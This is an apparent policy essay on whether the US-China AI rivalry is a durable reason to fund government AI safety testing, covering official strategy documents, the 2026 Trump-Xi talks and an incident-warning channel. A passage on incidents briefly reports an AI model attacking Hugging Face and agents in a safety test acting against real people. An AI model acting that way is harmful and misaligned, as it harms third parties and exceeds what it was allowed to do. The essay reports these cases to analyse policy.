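A race normally ends, and a programme that the public expects to end can lose its best argument for funding when it succeeds, as Apollo did. Official documents on AI differ on whether the AI race has an end.

| Document | Stated aim | How a government could tell that it had succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, report to Congress, 2024 | A programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI | By declaring that AGI exists, which experts dispute |
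| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Win the race and achieve global dominance | By choosing a measure, such as market share |
| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | Ensure that America keeps leading the world | It could not, because a lead needs defending every year |
| China's AI development plan, 2017 | Become a world leader in AI by 2030 | By claiming leadership in 2030, since the aim is vague |
| China's AI+ Initiative | Spread AI through the economy | By degrees, with no final point |
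| China's 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026 | "Explore development paths" for general AI | No target to meet |

American officials disagree about what winning the AI race with China means. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes much of US policy as based on the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an advantage so large that nobody else can catch up. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, instead said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". Under his definition, selling chips to China can count as progress, whereas under the first view it helps a rival reach AGI.

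*The Myth of the AI Race*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, criticizes the administration for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line. The dispute is over whether the first AGI would give its owner a permanent advantage. If it did not, the rival would have a comparable system some months later and the contest would continue. No one can know this in advance, but a president could announce a victory anyway, and some researchers already say AGI has arrived.

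Market leadership is the safest of these aims for a testing body, because foreign customers may want proof that each new version of an American system is secure. A race to AGI is the riskiest, because developers have the most to gain from skipping tests when they are close to reaching it. Staying ahead has no end date, but it does not require testing.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

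Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May they endorsed a relationship of "strategic stability", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and agreed to start talks on AI between the two governments. In September they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). The Chinese government's text on the agreement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls it AI.

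Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks. Trump opposed global rules for AI at the same gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

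The rivalry has hardly softened. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) called the détente fragile, and the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) had concluded after the May summit that strategic competition was unchanged.

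The talks have had no visible effect on budgets. The administration sent Congress its request for the testing centre before the first summit, and Congress has yet to pass the 2027 appropriation. Officials now refer to stability and shared risks in diplomatic statements but still describe a race in domestic ones. Kennedy's 1963 offer of a joint Moon mission upset NASA's allies in Congress within days, but AI testing has faced no comparable reaction.

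A thaw in relations might even help the testers. If the two governments exchange testing methods, each needs staff who understand them, and a warning about an incident is only useful if someone can judge how serious it is. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests cooperating on shared protocols and methods for verifying agreements, because this carries less risk of giving away dangerous abilities. The space station gained a similar second purpose when Russia joined in 1993. But neither government has said who will staff the incident channel or what happens after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). The Treasury has no AI testers of its own, so the centre is an obvious candidate, but officials could equally give the work to an intelligence agency.

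### Are incidents a steadier reason?

If the rivalry fades, public alarm is the most likely replacement as a reason to fund AI safety. OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and agents in one of AISI's tests acted against real people. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* describes weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation before the September agreement. Polls also suggest Americans care more about keeping AI under control than about beating China.

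Britain and the United States responded differently to the same summer's alarm. Britain added £120 million to AISI's budget. In the United States the main results were voluntary pledges, a task force and a planned system for reporting incidents, and the testing centre's budget was still $10 million in November. Alarm evidently creates demand for government action, but governments can choose cheaper responses than testing, such as asking companies to hire auditors.

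Attention rises after an incident and then fades, as Downs described, whereas a rival is there every year when Congress writes the budget. Good testing makes the problem worse, because dangers caught before release never become news. But AI companies are giving agents more access to people's accounts and computers, so serious incidents may become frequent enough to sustain attention. The race may also contribute to incidents. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames the Hugging Face attack on reckless experiments by people who believe that humanity's fate depends on winning. He is inferring their motives, and ordinary carelessness would also explain the attack.

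Public alarm has the most lasting effect when legislators quickly turn it into law. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 Americans. Congress had been considering a new drug law for years, and in 1938 it passed one that required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. The public forgot the elixir, but companies still need the Food and Drug Administration's approval to sell a new drug. People remember this case because it succeeded, and many scandals have produced no such law. Still, it suggests that an incident is better used to create a permanent legal duty than to justify an annual budget request.

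Advocates of the rivalry justification can also argue that even temporary funding is worth having. If Congress adds the $17 million the president requested to the centre's $10 million, and the rivalry then fades, the centre might keep the same share of its peak funding as NASA (39%) or missile defence (62%) did. It would then have $11 million to $17 million a year in constant prices, at least as much as it has now. This estimate is optimistic, since the centre has no equivalent of NASA's installations or missile defence's contractors to help protect its budget. It also doesn't show what work the remaining staff would do. A centre that had hired specialists in Chinese models might keep those posts and have nobody left who could test an American model before release.
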